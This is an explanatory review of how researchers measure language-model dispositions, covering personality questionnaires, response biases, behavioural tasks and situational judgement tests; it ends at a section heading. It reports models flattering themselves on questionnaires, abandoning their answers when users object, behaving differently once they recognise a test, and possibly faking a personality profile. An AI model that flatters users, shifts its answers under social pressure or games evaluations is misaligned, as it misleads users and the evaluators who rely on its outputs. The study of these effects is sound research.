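# Measuring the dispositions of language models without personality questionnaires

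## What a personality questionnaire assumes when a model answers it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further, or "instruction-tuned", to follow requests and hold a conversation. Two assistants can differ a good deal in manner, for example in whether they give way when a user objects or whether they recommend a gamble over a safe option. Such tendencies are dispositions if they hold across many situations. Calling them dispositions does not imply that the model feels anything.

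To describe dispositions, researchers have mostly borrowed from the study of human personality. Psychologists score people on traits such as agreeableness or impulsiveness. The set of traits they use most is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and distress). They usually measure traits with a questionnaire on which people rate statements about themselves, and the resulting score is a self-report. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the questionnaires that researchers have given to models. These include the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), the 300-item IPIP-NEO, and a 27-item scale for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

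Researchers who distrust questionnaire results have tried laboratory tasks, situational tests, ratings of transcripts, choices with consequences, and measurements inside the network. Judging these methods requires some knowledge of how the questionnaire works and where it goes wrong.

### From an answer to a trait score

One BFI statement reads "I see myself as someone who is talkative". *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) prints typical prompts for such items. The prompt contains the statement and five phrases, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and instructs the model to return only one of them. The researcher then converts the phrase to a number from 5 down to 1, so "Agree a little" becomes 4.

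Talkativeness counts towards extraversion, so this item is forward-keyed, meaning that a higher number indicates more of the trait. If the next statement is "is reserved", agreement indicates less extraversion, so the researcher reverses the number by subtracting it from 6. A model that disagrees a little (2) gets 6 − 2 = 4. The trait score is the average over all the extraversion items, here (4 + 4) / 2 = 4.

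If the model agrees a little with both statements, the first item gives 4, the second gives 6 − 4 = 2, and the average is 3, the middle of the scale. A moderately outgoing person also gets 3, so the score alone does not distinguish a moderate respondent from one that contradicts itself.

Psychologists check several properties of a score before they trust it. One is reliability, the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. If a model scores 4.1 on extraversion today and 4.0 in a fresh conversation tomorrow, the measure is reliable in that respect. A drop from 4.1 to 2.6 would show that it isn't. Most papers report a related property, internal consistency, usually as Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is high when respondents who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others, and the usual minimum is 0.7.

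Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same trait. If ten models take two extraversion questionnaires, the models that score high on one should also score high on the other. A criterion is a fact from outside the questionnaire that researchers check scores against. For agreeableness, it might be how often a model abandons a correct answer because a user disputes it.

A questionnaire score can be reliable without measuring personality. Suppose three models ignore what the statements mean, and the first answers 2 to everything, the second 3 and the third 5. On a scale made only of forward-keyed items, every item ranks the three in the same order, so alpha reaches its maximum of 1. Retesting gives the same scores, and even convergent validity looks perfect if the second questionnaire also has only forward-keyed items. The scores reflect a habit of using one end of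 the scale, which can be detected only with reverse-keyed items or an outside criterion. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found that five of the 56 models they tested each gave the same number in reply to all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO.

### Why researchers dispute the scores

The early objections came from simple experiments on models now several generations old. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took three prompt templates from three earlier studies, all meant to pose the same question, and ran the 300 items through each. ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57, 3.22 or 2.47 depending on the template. They also reversed the order of the options, a change that makes no difference to human results. Over both experiments, ChatGPT's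 answers differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons, and those of three Llama 2 models in 19 to 26 of 30. The pattern in ChatGPT's scores is more informative than this count, because all five traits rose and fell together across templates, neuroticism along with extraversion, which suggests that the template was setting the overall level of the answers.

Researchers who checked whether models answer personality questionnaires consistently soon found contradictions. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) defined an "agree bias" as the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after reversal. A consistent respondent has a bias of about zero, and the average was also about zero among roughly a million people who took the same 50-item test online. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, and that of GPT-3.5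 and Llama 2 was about 1.5, on an answer scale that spans four points. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of the humans, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

A model's answers can also shift towards what people approve of when it receives several items at once. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five test in batches of different sizes. When the batch grew from one question to twenty, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20. Across the five traits, the scores moved an average of 1.20 human standard deviations towards the socially desirable end. Given five items, GPT-4 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling it that it was taking one changed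 its scores about as much as showing it five items. Rewording every item in reverse cut the shift roughly in half, so a tendency to agree with items explains at most part of it. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, stayed above 0.8 for every subscale.

Newer models still do this. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that 18 of 22 recent models had elevated scores on an inventory's built-in "lie scale", a set of items that detects when people present themselves too favourably. GPT-5.5 was among the four exceptions.

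The remaining objection is that a model's answers may not reflect the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding which items rise and fall together across respondents. In human data, the items of a Big Five questionnaire sort into five fairly clean groups, which is the main justification for adding them up into five scores. Sühr and colleagues had three models complete a 60-item questionnaire in the character of 100 fictional people, and none of the models reproduced the five groups. Human answers do not fit the simplest version of the five-trait model well either, but they come close to the accepted standard once the analysis includes an extra factor for a general tendency to agree. That analysis never reached a solution for the models' answers. Alpha was still between 0.70 and 0.94, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the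 questionnaire works on models.

It is less clear what replaces the human structure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Statements about inner life tended to go with one end of the component and socially desirable statements with the other. Those two properties and four others explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component, so this interpretation is partial. Still, if one common tendency accounts for nearly half of the differences between models on tests of empathy, mindfulness, values and personality, a difference in empathy scores may not reflect a difference in empathy.

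Meyer and colleagues make the most general version of the case. For each respondent, they average the raw answers to forward-keyed items (F) and to reverse-keyed items (R). On a five-point scale, the trait estimate is 3 + (F − R)/2 and the bias estimate is (F + R)/2 − 3. The model that agreed a little with both "talkative" and "reserved" has F = R = 4, so its trait estimate is 3 and its bias estimate is +1. F and R should correlate negatively across respondents who differ mainly in the trait and positively across respondents who differ mainly in bias. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

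That percentage measures differences between models, so it would also be high if every model shared one firm character. This explanation is less plausible because the trait estimates bunch near the middle of the scale on all five traits, where a respondent who ignored the content would land. More capable models seem somewhat less biased. The ten proprietary models showed less bias than the 46 open ones, many of which are small, but still more than the average human. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion about current frontier models.

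A person answering "I lose my temper" can recall times when they did. Gupta and colleagues ask whether a model has any comparable knowledge of its own tendencies. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) report that what models say about themselves often predicts their behavior poorly.

### The case for the questionnaire

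The strongest defence of giving models these questionnaires is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The researchers tested 18 models, presenting each item with a short biography (a typical line is "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"), an instruction and an answer format. Combining 50 biographies, five instructions and five answer formats gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The researchers showed one item at a time and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers, instead of letting it write freely.

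Under these conditions, the larger instruction-tuned models did well. Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model, had reliability figures in the mid to high 0.90s. For the best two models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI had an average correlation of 0.90. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, failed, with a correlation of about zero for Llama 2. The team also compared the personality scores with eleven other tests, which covered aggression, mood, values and creativity. In the larger tuned models, the results mostly related to personality as they do in people.

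Those eleven tests are also questionnaires, so the agreement could come from the shared format. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also checked free text. Four models wrote social media posts as 2,250 assigned personas, and separate software rated the personality in the posts. Questionnaire scores and text ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, well above the 0.38 found in humans.

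This is good evidence that a capable model plays an assigned character consistently, on a form and in a post. It is weaker evidence about the assistant a user meets by default, because the same prompt set both the questionnaire answers and the tone of the posts. Gupta and colleagues had made a similar objection to an earlier version of the design, which they said resembles asking one person to take a test many times in different roles and then declaring the test valid. The abstract of the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The defenders vary the character within a model, while Meyer's team compares models that have no assigned character, which is the comparison someone choosing between two assistants needs.

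Other researchers prefer to fix the questionnaire. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a test with 30 pairs of statements, each pair matched to be about equally flattering. The model indicates which statement in each pair fits it better and by how much. Because of the matching, the model can't easily make a good impression by choosing the more flattering statement, but its answer is still a self-description.

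### Five questions for any replacement

A method that does away with the rating scale may keep other assumptions of the questionnaire, and five questions help to find them.

The Big Five traits, such as agreeableness, summarise how people differ from one another. A researcher who measures agreeableness by watching a model negotiate no longer relies on the model's self-description, but still assumes that agreeableness is a single trait in models and that models differ in it. Researchers can avoid this assumption by basing trait names on how models behave, but they then lose the human research behind the familiar terms.

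Published inventories are probably in the training data, and a model that recognises a test may respond to being tested rather than to what the items ask. Paraphrasing did little to reduce the drift that Salecha and colleagues measured. Balanced keying matters as much as new items. Meyer and colleagues point out that a choice between two lotteries has its own version of forward and reverse keying. If the risky lottery is always labelled B, a model that tends to choose B will appear to be risk-seeking.

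*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) separates self-assessment, in which a model describes itself, from what psychologists call objective personality testing, which infers traits from patterns in behaviour. Other tests fall between the two, such as asking a model to pick what it would do in a story. The model then has a concrete case to consider, but its answer has no consequences.

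Questionnaires are easier to score than free text, since anyone can subtract the reverse-scored answers from 6 and take an average. Free text has to be rated by a person, a second language model or software like that used on the social media posts, and the rater's own biases affect the score.

A second questionnaire is a poor criterion for checking the first, because a habit of agreeing or of giving the flattering answer raises or lowers both scores at once. A better criterion is the model's behavior in a different format, under a prompt that does not name the trait. For example, a test could record whether the model gives up a correct answer under pressure.

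## Laboratory tasks that record what a model does

Experimental psychologists often measure a trait by setting up a situation in which it should affect a choice, then recording the choice. Researchers can do the same with a language model if the situation can be presented entirely in text. They record what the model does, such as how many cards it turns over or whether it withdraws a verdict, so they don't have to rely on its description of its own character.

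Four such tasks recur in work on models. *The Personality Illusion* used them to check whether questionnaire scores predict behavior. Largely the same team used them again in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) to find out why the scores had mostly failed to predict it.

### From a prompt to a score

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. In the version that Kocielnik and colleagues gave to models, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds. Every safe card earns points. One to three cards are loss cards, and turning over any of them cancels the round's earnings and adds a penalty. The prompt gives the points per card, the penalty and the number of loss cards, and the model replies with a single whole number.

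In a round with 15 points per card, two loss cards among 32 cards and a penalty of 75, a model that replies "7" has a chance of (25 × 24)/(32 × 31), or about 0.60, of missing both loss cards. It earns 105 points if it misses them and loses 75 if it doesn't, for an average of about +34, the highest of any reply.

| Cards turned over | Chance of missing both loss cards | Average points | Risk score (1–5) |
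|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | +34 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.24 | +1 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 0.06 | −50 | 4.0 |

The outcome of the gamble does not affect the score. The researchers average the number of cards chosen over the 20 rounds. To plot this average, x, beside other tasks, they convert it to a five-point scale with the formula 1 + 4(x/32). Choosing half the deck scores 3.0, which they label moderate risk, although in this round that choice earns almost nothing. A high score can result from a liking for risk or from bad arithmetic.

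The sycophancy task adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which one person faced a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer, but replaces the group with a single user. The model answers "yes" or "no" to a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a line in which the user favours the opposite answer. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches (the later paper uses 52 dilemmas). Unlike Asch's questions, the dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, so switching isn't necessarily a mistake. The score also doesn't correct for the randomness in how models choose their words, which would probably change a few answers on a second asking even without the user's opinion.

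In the honesty task, the model answers a general-knowledge question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees the question with its own answer and rates its confidence again. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the first rating with the facts using the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and correctness. A confidence of 9 out of 10 scores 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. A second score compares the two ratings. This task is the closest of the four to a questionnaire, since it asks the model to rate itself, but the first rating can be checked against the facts. "Honesty" is too broad a name for what the task measures, because a model with well-calibrated confidence could still deceive people.

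The last task adapts the Implicit Association Test. In the original, people sort words with two keys, and psychologists compare their speed when the pairings fit a stereotype with their speed when they don't. Reaction time means little for a model, so the text version gives it a list such as "peace, violence, love, hostile" and instructs it to write "Black" or "White" after each word. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. The human test relies on a difference in speed that people find hard to control, whereas the model makes an open choice between two labels.

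### Whether questionnaire scores predict the choices

For its main test, *The Personality Illusion* used 12 instruction-tuned models, six small and six large, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire on self-regulation (the ability to control impulses and pursue goals) and the four tasks. The team ran everything 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of words is). They gave the questionnaires and the tasks in separate conversations.

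The researchers took their predictions from studies of people, such as that agreeable people tend to conform more and that people with good self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. For each prediction they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how behavior changes with a trait score while giving every temperature and system prompt its own baseline. Without those baselines, a system prompt that raised both the trait score and the behavior could look like a link between the two. They recorded only whether each estimate had the same sign as in people, so guessing would produce 50% agreement.

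About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction. Among all links, the share in the expected direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Qwen3 235B reached 82% and was the only model clearly above chance; GPT-4o's 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 64% were within the margin of error. The links were also unstable, with significant results in opposite directions for large and small models. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the six large models pooled together, as it does in people, but with less among the six small ones.

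Assigned personas changed the models' questionnaire scores far more than their choices. Prompts that described an agreeable character strongly raised self-reported agreeableness under all three prompting methods tested, but sycophancy mostly stayed the same. A persona with strong self-regulation raised the self-regulation score but did not reliably change how many cards the models turned over.

Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, so it would be unfair to expect strong links here. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which the correlation rarely exceeds about 0.20. But a correlation that weak can't explain agreement near 50%. If a correlation of 0.20 held across a model's 27 runs, a simple estimate from those runs would have the right sign about five times in six.

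A more serious difficulty is that the 27 scores within one model differ because of temperature, a bland system prompt and chance, whereas people's scores differ because the people do. Kocielnik and colleagues later measured how far such differences recur when a model retakes the Big Five questionnaire in a new conversation under the same settings. The correlations ranged from 0.01 for openness to 0.10 for neuroticism. Variation that doesn't recur on a second questionnaire is unlikely to predict behavior in a task. The near-chance results are therefore good evidence against treating a model's run-to-run fluctuations as meaningful, but much weaker evidence that its average score is uninformative.

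### Asking about the behavior itself

The later paper tries a questionnaire with a better chance of predicting behavior. It is based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. The theory holds that the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform that act. Intention depends on attitude (whether the act seems a good idea), subjective norm (whether others expect it) and perceived behavioral control (whether one feels able to do it). The questionnaire items name the action and the occasion. Intention correlates with behavior in people at about 0.47, according to a meta-analysis that Kocielnik and colleagues cite.

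For each task the team wrote two opposed policies, which in the card task were "a loss-averse strategy" and "a gain-seeking strategy". The model first rated 13 statements about one policy on a scale from 1 to 7. One of the card task statements expressed an intention to stick to the loss-averse strategy for all 20 rounds. The model then did the task, and no prompt told it to follow the policy or to be consistent. The behavior score was higher when the model's choices more closely fit the policy it had just rated.

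The design crossed three comparisons:

- items from the Theory of Planned Behavior against the Big Five Inventory;
- ratings and task in one shared conversation against two separate ones;
- the same 27 settings as before against 30 short personas, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower".

The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, all of them older than today's leading systems.

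In a shared conversation and with the 27 settings, the specific items had a mean correlation of 0.40 with behavior across the three tasks that the team treats as under deliberate control (cards, sycophancy and honesty). This is within the range for people. The Big Five scores had almost no relation to behavior. In each of those three tasks, the strongest trait correlation was 0.06 or 0.07. Of the 88 correlations across all models and tasks, three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

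The comparison favors the specific items because they name the task and a policy, and the behavior score measures fit with that same policy. The Big Five items mention neither. The team says this is intentional, because it wants to test specificity. But it affects how to interpret the 0.40 correlation. In every task except the cards, the observations form two clusters, one for each policy, and the correlation comes from the difference between the clusters. The researchers also compared pairs of runs that differed only in policy, to test whether a larger difference in ratings went with a larger difference in behavior. The correlation between these differences was 0.46 for the cards and −0.02 for sycophancy. This check doesn't work for honesty, where the two policies are not opposites. So the ratings can indicate which of two policies a model will lean towards, but outside the card task there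 is little sign that a slightly stronger intention goes with slightly more of the behavior.

All these correlations compare runs of the same model. The study has only 11 data points for testing whether models with higher scores behave differently from other models. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as expected from research on humans. In the association test, however, openness had a significant link in the opposite direction to the one expected, and the other six combinations of trait and task showed no reliable link.

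### What remains when the answer is out of sight

A model's questionnaire ratings can agree with its behavior for two reasons. Something lasting that the model acquired in training may shape both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call common-cause coupling. Or the questionnaire may still be in the conversation when the task begins, and the model may continue in line with that text, which they call priming. Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations rules out priming, because the model then has no record of its ratings.

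The table gives the correlation between ratings and behavior with and without a shared conversation. The last column shows how well behavior in one arrangement predicts behavior in the other under matched settings.

| Task | Ratings and behavior, shared conversation | Ratings and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one arrangement and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
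| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Word association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy the link disappears because the questionnaire in effect acted as an instruction. The models gave way to the user on roughly 0% of dilemmas after rating statements about independent judgement, compared with 43% after rating statements about deferring to the user and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. The ratings changed much less, correlating at 0.59 between the two arrangements. A tester who asks a model about its independence and then checks for sycophancy in the same chat could wrongly conclude that the model isn't sycophantic.

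Even the Big Five Inventory, which mentions no policy, had this effect. When it was in the conversation, the models gave way 17% of the time instead of 55% and turned over an average of 13.2 cards per round instead of 8.9. The scores themselves did not predict either behavior.

Of the 11 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link overall once the conversations were separate. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B, which had the best result in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

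The team's strongest evidence for a common cause is on honesty, and they call it provisional. Three models with correlations of 0.86 or more raise the average to 0.53, while seven others are at 0.15 or below. Using separate conversations rules out priming but does not show that a shared state exists. Training could give a model a fixed preference for one policy on paper and a fixed way of reporting confidence, and the two could happen to match. Distinguishing a shared state from such a coincidence would require measurements inside the network, which the team could not make on the proprietary models.

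The negative correlation for word association needs even more careful interpretation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to a pattern in people, where trying to suppress a bias can go with a stronger bias. The scoring allows a simpler explanation. Suppose a model rates "unbiased categorisation" 7 and "fast intuitive categorisation" 3, then sorts the words stereotypically both times. Its behavior better fits the policy it rated lower, so the correlation between rating and fit is strongly negative even though the behavior never changed. In the check on matched pairs, the link shrinks to 0.16. The result does establish that models endorse unbiased sorting but then sort with a bias, and that they sort in nearly the same way whether or not a questionnaire comes first.

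Personas made self-reports more repeatable, most of all for openness, whose correlation between conversations rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But they did not restore the link in any model that had lost it. In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and for sycophancy it rose only from −0.07 to 0.09. These results partly answer the objection about fluctuating scores, because openness was now fairly stable and still had almost no relation to honesty (−0.08) or word association (0.09) in a shared conversation. Its correlation with the card task rose to 0.21, about as strong as the correlation between broad traits and single acts in people. The team treats that increase as suggestive.

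### Scenarios tried out on people first

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) object that the classic tasks involve several traits at once. The number of cards a person turns over, for example, may depend on anxiety, curiosity and self-control. The team therefore wrote short scenarios that each target one facet of a Big Five trait, such as sociability within extraversion. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as the points to allocate or the extra price to pay, and then explains the decision in about 50 words. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, uses both to assign a trait score from 1 to 5.

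People did the scenarios first, along with a standard Big Five questionnaire. The researchers kept a scenario only if its scores correlated with people's self-reports on the same facet. They revised the scenarios that failed and tested them on more people, for three rounds. They ended up with eleven scenarios, each with data from 47 or 94 people. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. The team notes that this procedure can inflate the correlations, because a scenario that gets several attempts may pass by chance. They have not yet tested the final set on new participants.

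Yang and colleagues then gave the questionnaire and the scenarios to 14 models. They adjusted the judge's scores so that a response at a given rank received the score typical of people at that rank. They then calculated each model's gap by squaring the difference between its questionnaire and scenario scores on each of the five traits and averaging over traits and three runs. A model whose two scores differ by one point on every trait has a gap of 1.

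The gap between questionnaire and scenario scores was 0.445 for people. Eleven of the 14 models had larger gaps, up to 1.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.17 for MiniMax-M2.5. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap, 0.19, but only because both sets of scores stayed near the middle of the scale. It barely distinguished the traits, so its small gap is not evidence of a consistent character. The pattern was most regular for neuroticism, where 13 of the 14 models described themselves as calmer than their decisions suggested. GLM-5, for example, scored 1.08 on the questionnaire and 3.39 in the scenarios. Models tend to give flattering answers on questionnaires, which may explain much of the gap.

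The gap is a difference in score levels, so it doesn't show whether self-reports rank the models correctly. Yang and colleagues don't report the correlation between questionnaire and scenario scores, but their published averages allow a rough calculation. Across the 14 models, the correlation is 0.45 for conscientiousness, −0.42 for neuroticism, and between −0.17 and 0.08 for the other three traits. None is statistically significant, which with 14 models would require a correlation above about 0.53 in either direction. This evidence gives a buyer no reason to expect that the model with the lowest self-reported neuroticism will make the calmest decisions.

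Personas again affected questionnaire answers more reliably than decisions. When the team assigned characters with a target score of 4 or 2 on a trait, decisions missed the target by more than self-reports did in 12 of 14 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average miss was 0.31 points on the questionnaire and 0.54 in the scenarios.

The researchers narrowed the gap by having the model list its traits, identify those relevant to the situation and plan an action consistent with them before deciding. This lowered the average gap from 1.13 to 0.89 and helped 12 of 13 models. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its persona reduced the gap by about four fifths as much. The result fits well with priming, in which a model's decisions match its self-description more closely when that description is in context.

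### Whether the task means the same thing for a model

A correlation among people shows that a scenario measures a trait in people. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using the scenario on models assumes the link carries over. The older tasks depend on the same assumption, and the card game shows how it could fail. Without a questionnaire in the conversation, the models turned over an average of 8.9 cards per round, close to their 8.1 after rating the cautious policy, and Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that caution is their default. But if all combinations of points, penalties and loss cards in the game are equally common, turning over about 8 cards earns the most on average, so the models' average fits competent play as well as it fits caution. Comparing each choice with the best choice for that round would help separate the two, and the prompts already contain the numbers needed.

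The prompts themselves affect how the model responds. In the later paper's card and sycophancy tasks, the system prompt tells the model that it is a participant in a behavioral study, and instructs it to answer in the first person and not to mention being an AI. The model is therefore playing a role and has been told it is being tested, although the task is meant to show the assistant's own tendencies. Limiting replies to a single number or word also excludes things a model would often do in an ordinary chat, such as asking a question or explaining why both answers to a dilemma are defensible.

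The scenarios resemble self-report in another way, because the judge scores the model's explanation together with the number. A model may therefore score higher on compassion for the same decision if it gives a warm-sounding reason. Four human raters agreed closely with the judge, so errors in applying the scoring rules are unlikely, but this agreement doesn't show that the explanation reflects what produced the decision.

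Each of the four older tasks covers a single situation, which is too little to establish a disposition. Neither paper that uses them tested the models on a second task for risk-taking or sycophancy, so a model that takes the risk of turning over 20 cards might still recommend a safe pension. *ActTraitBench* has two or three scenarios for each Big Five trait, which is better but still few. More situations are needed because, in the sycophancy task, an unrelated questionnaire earlier in the conversation changed how often the models gave way.

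## Situational judgement tests with fixed answer options

Each item in a situational judgement test describes a concrete problem and offers several courses of action. Items are only a few sentences long, so researchers can give a model thousands of different situations, whereas the card game and the sycophancy task each cover one. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes closed-ended tests, which supply the answer options, from open-ended ones, in which the respondent writes a reply. Closed-ended tests need no judge to score them, because the researcher decides beforehand which trait each option counts towards and then tallies the choices.

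The format comes from personnel selection, where employers use it as a cheap simulation of the job. In *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019) report average correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 between scores and outcomes such as job performance and leadership. *Assessing professionalism in mental health clinicians* reports that scores also often correlate with emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Prediction improves when the outcome closely matches what the test targets. *PREview scores and applicant conduct indicators* cites a British study in which medical students' scores were only modestly linked to later disciplinary action. There is little consensus on what the tests measure. A high score may reflect a trait or knowledge of how a good employee should act, which a language model could have picked up from its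 training text.

### From 71 questionnaire items to 8,000 scenarios

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduced TRAIT, an early large situational judgement test for language models. It covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers started with the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and a Dark Triad questionnaire, which GPT-4 expanded into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, they drew 20 situations at random from a database of 6.45 million statements about everyday life. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a scenario around each, which made 8,000 questions.

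One of these chains begins with the questionnaire item "I'm outgoing and sociable". GPT-4 turned it into a preference for sociable hobbies over quiet ones. In the final scenario, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The two sociable options are to keep the walks social and to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. The other two are to walk alone and to take up a quiet hobby.

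The researchers read the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A to D, rather than having it write an answer, then repeat the question with the high and low options swapped. The swap serves the same purpose as reverse-keyed items in a questionnaire. The option with the highest average probability across the two orders counts as the model's choice, and the trait score is the percentage of questions on which that choice is a "high" option. GPT-4's agreeableness score of 86 means that it chose an agreeable option on 86% of the agreeableness questions.

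Two psychology professionals judged whether an option was high or low on the trait for a sample of 200 items. They were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The options therefore express the trait levels the researchers intended, but they are transparent enough that a capable model could probably fake a profile.

The team then told eight models, seven of them with only two to eight billion parameters, to be an assistant with high or low extraversion, and did the same for the other traits. For the Big Five, TRAIT scores moved in the instructed direction in 77.5% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the BFI. Because the prompt names the trait, this result shows that models can match the options to a trait word, but not whether a model's default score predicts anything outside the test.

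TRAIT's clearest advantage is that models refuse far fewer of its questions. When models could reply freely, they refused 53.9% of the BFI items, often saying that an AI has no personal feelings, but only 3.1% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. TRAIT's questions describe situations, such as a user wanting advice about a walk, that give a model little reason to refuse.

The gain in reliability is narrower. The table gives the percentage of items on which a model's answer changed when the researchers altered something that should not affect it.

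| What the researchers changed | BFI | TRAIT, Big Five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction template (three versions) | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Order of the options | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Wording of the item | 22.9% | 24.5% |

Most of the improvement is in option order, but 33.5% is still far from stable, since a model that chose between high and low at random would switch between them half the time. Averaging over both orders keeps option position from biasing the score.

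Answers also varied a good deal between scenarios that GPT-4 had written from the same description. On extraversion, the five answers split three to two for 53.1% of descriptions. The researchers point out that people's behavior depends on context too. But a model that picked the extraverted option at random 36% of the time, roughly the typical rate for these models, would also split three to two on 53% of descriptions. Knowing how a model answered one variation therefore does little to predict how it will answer the next, although an average over the whole scale can still be informative.

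These averages do vary with training. Instruction-tuned models scored 78.3 on agreeableness and 9.3 on the Dark Triad traits, against 66.7 and 27.0 for base models. Instruction tuning raised Llama 2 7B's agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered its psychopathy by 49.8. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers changed no trait by more than 2.7 points. A test of character should detect the effect of instruction tuning, but a test of whether a model gives sensible advice would also detect it.

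### Police scenarios with six competing options

Each TRAIT question concerns a single trait. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead built scenarios with six options, one for each trait in the HEXACO model. HEXACO has counterparts to the Big Five traits and adds a sixth, honesty-humility, which underlies behaviour such as refusing a large bribe. Emotionality replaces neuroticism, and the boundary between emotionality and agreeableness differs somewhat from the one in the Big Five.

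Experts in personality and organisational psychology wrote 20 scenarios about police work. In one of them, an officer answers an alarm at a closed store and finds the door pried open. Guidelines require waiting for backup, but the suspect could leave in the meantime. The conscientious option is to secure the perimeter and confirm when backup will arrive, and the extraverted one is to approach the entrance and call out.

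GPT-4.1 then expanded the 20 scenarios into 4,000 for about $150. The researchers varied attributes such as urgency, physical threat, the clarity of the rules and the time of day, and the model rewrote a base scenario to fit each combination. Many of the new options suited several traits at once, which the team calls "trait bleed". An LLM judge therefore rated how cleanly each option fitted its intended trait from 1 to 5, and GPT-4.1 rewrote every option that scored below 5.

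A psychologist and a patrol officer rated 30 of the finished scenarios. Their average ratings for trait fit were between 4.87 and 5.00, but the scoring instructions showed which trait each option was supposed to express, which makes high ratings easier to give. Their average rating for realism was 3.83, while GPT-4o mini gave all 30 scenarios a perfect 5 for realism. The rewriting made the situations more dramatic than planned. The team had specified high urgency for 32% of the scenarios and clear rules for 33%. When an LLM judge read 1,000 of them without seeing those settings, it classed 56% as highly urgent and only 7% as having clear rules.

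Most of the results come from Gemma-3-4b-Instruct, a small Google model with four billion parameters, which played police officers that GPT-4.1 invented. Each persona combines demographic details, material from a police memoir and one of eight character types, such as the "Tough Cop" or the harmony-seeking "Reciprocator".

### From choices to trait scores

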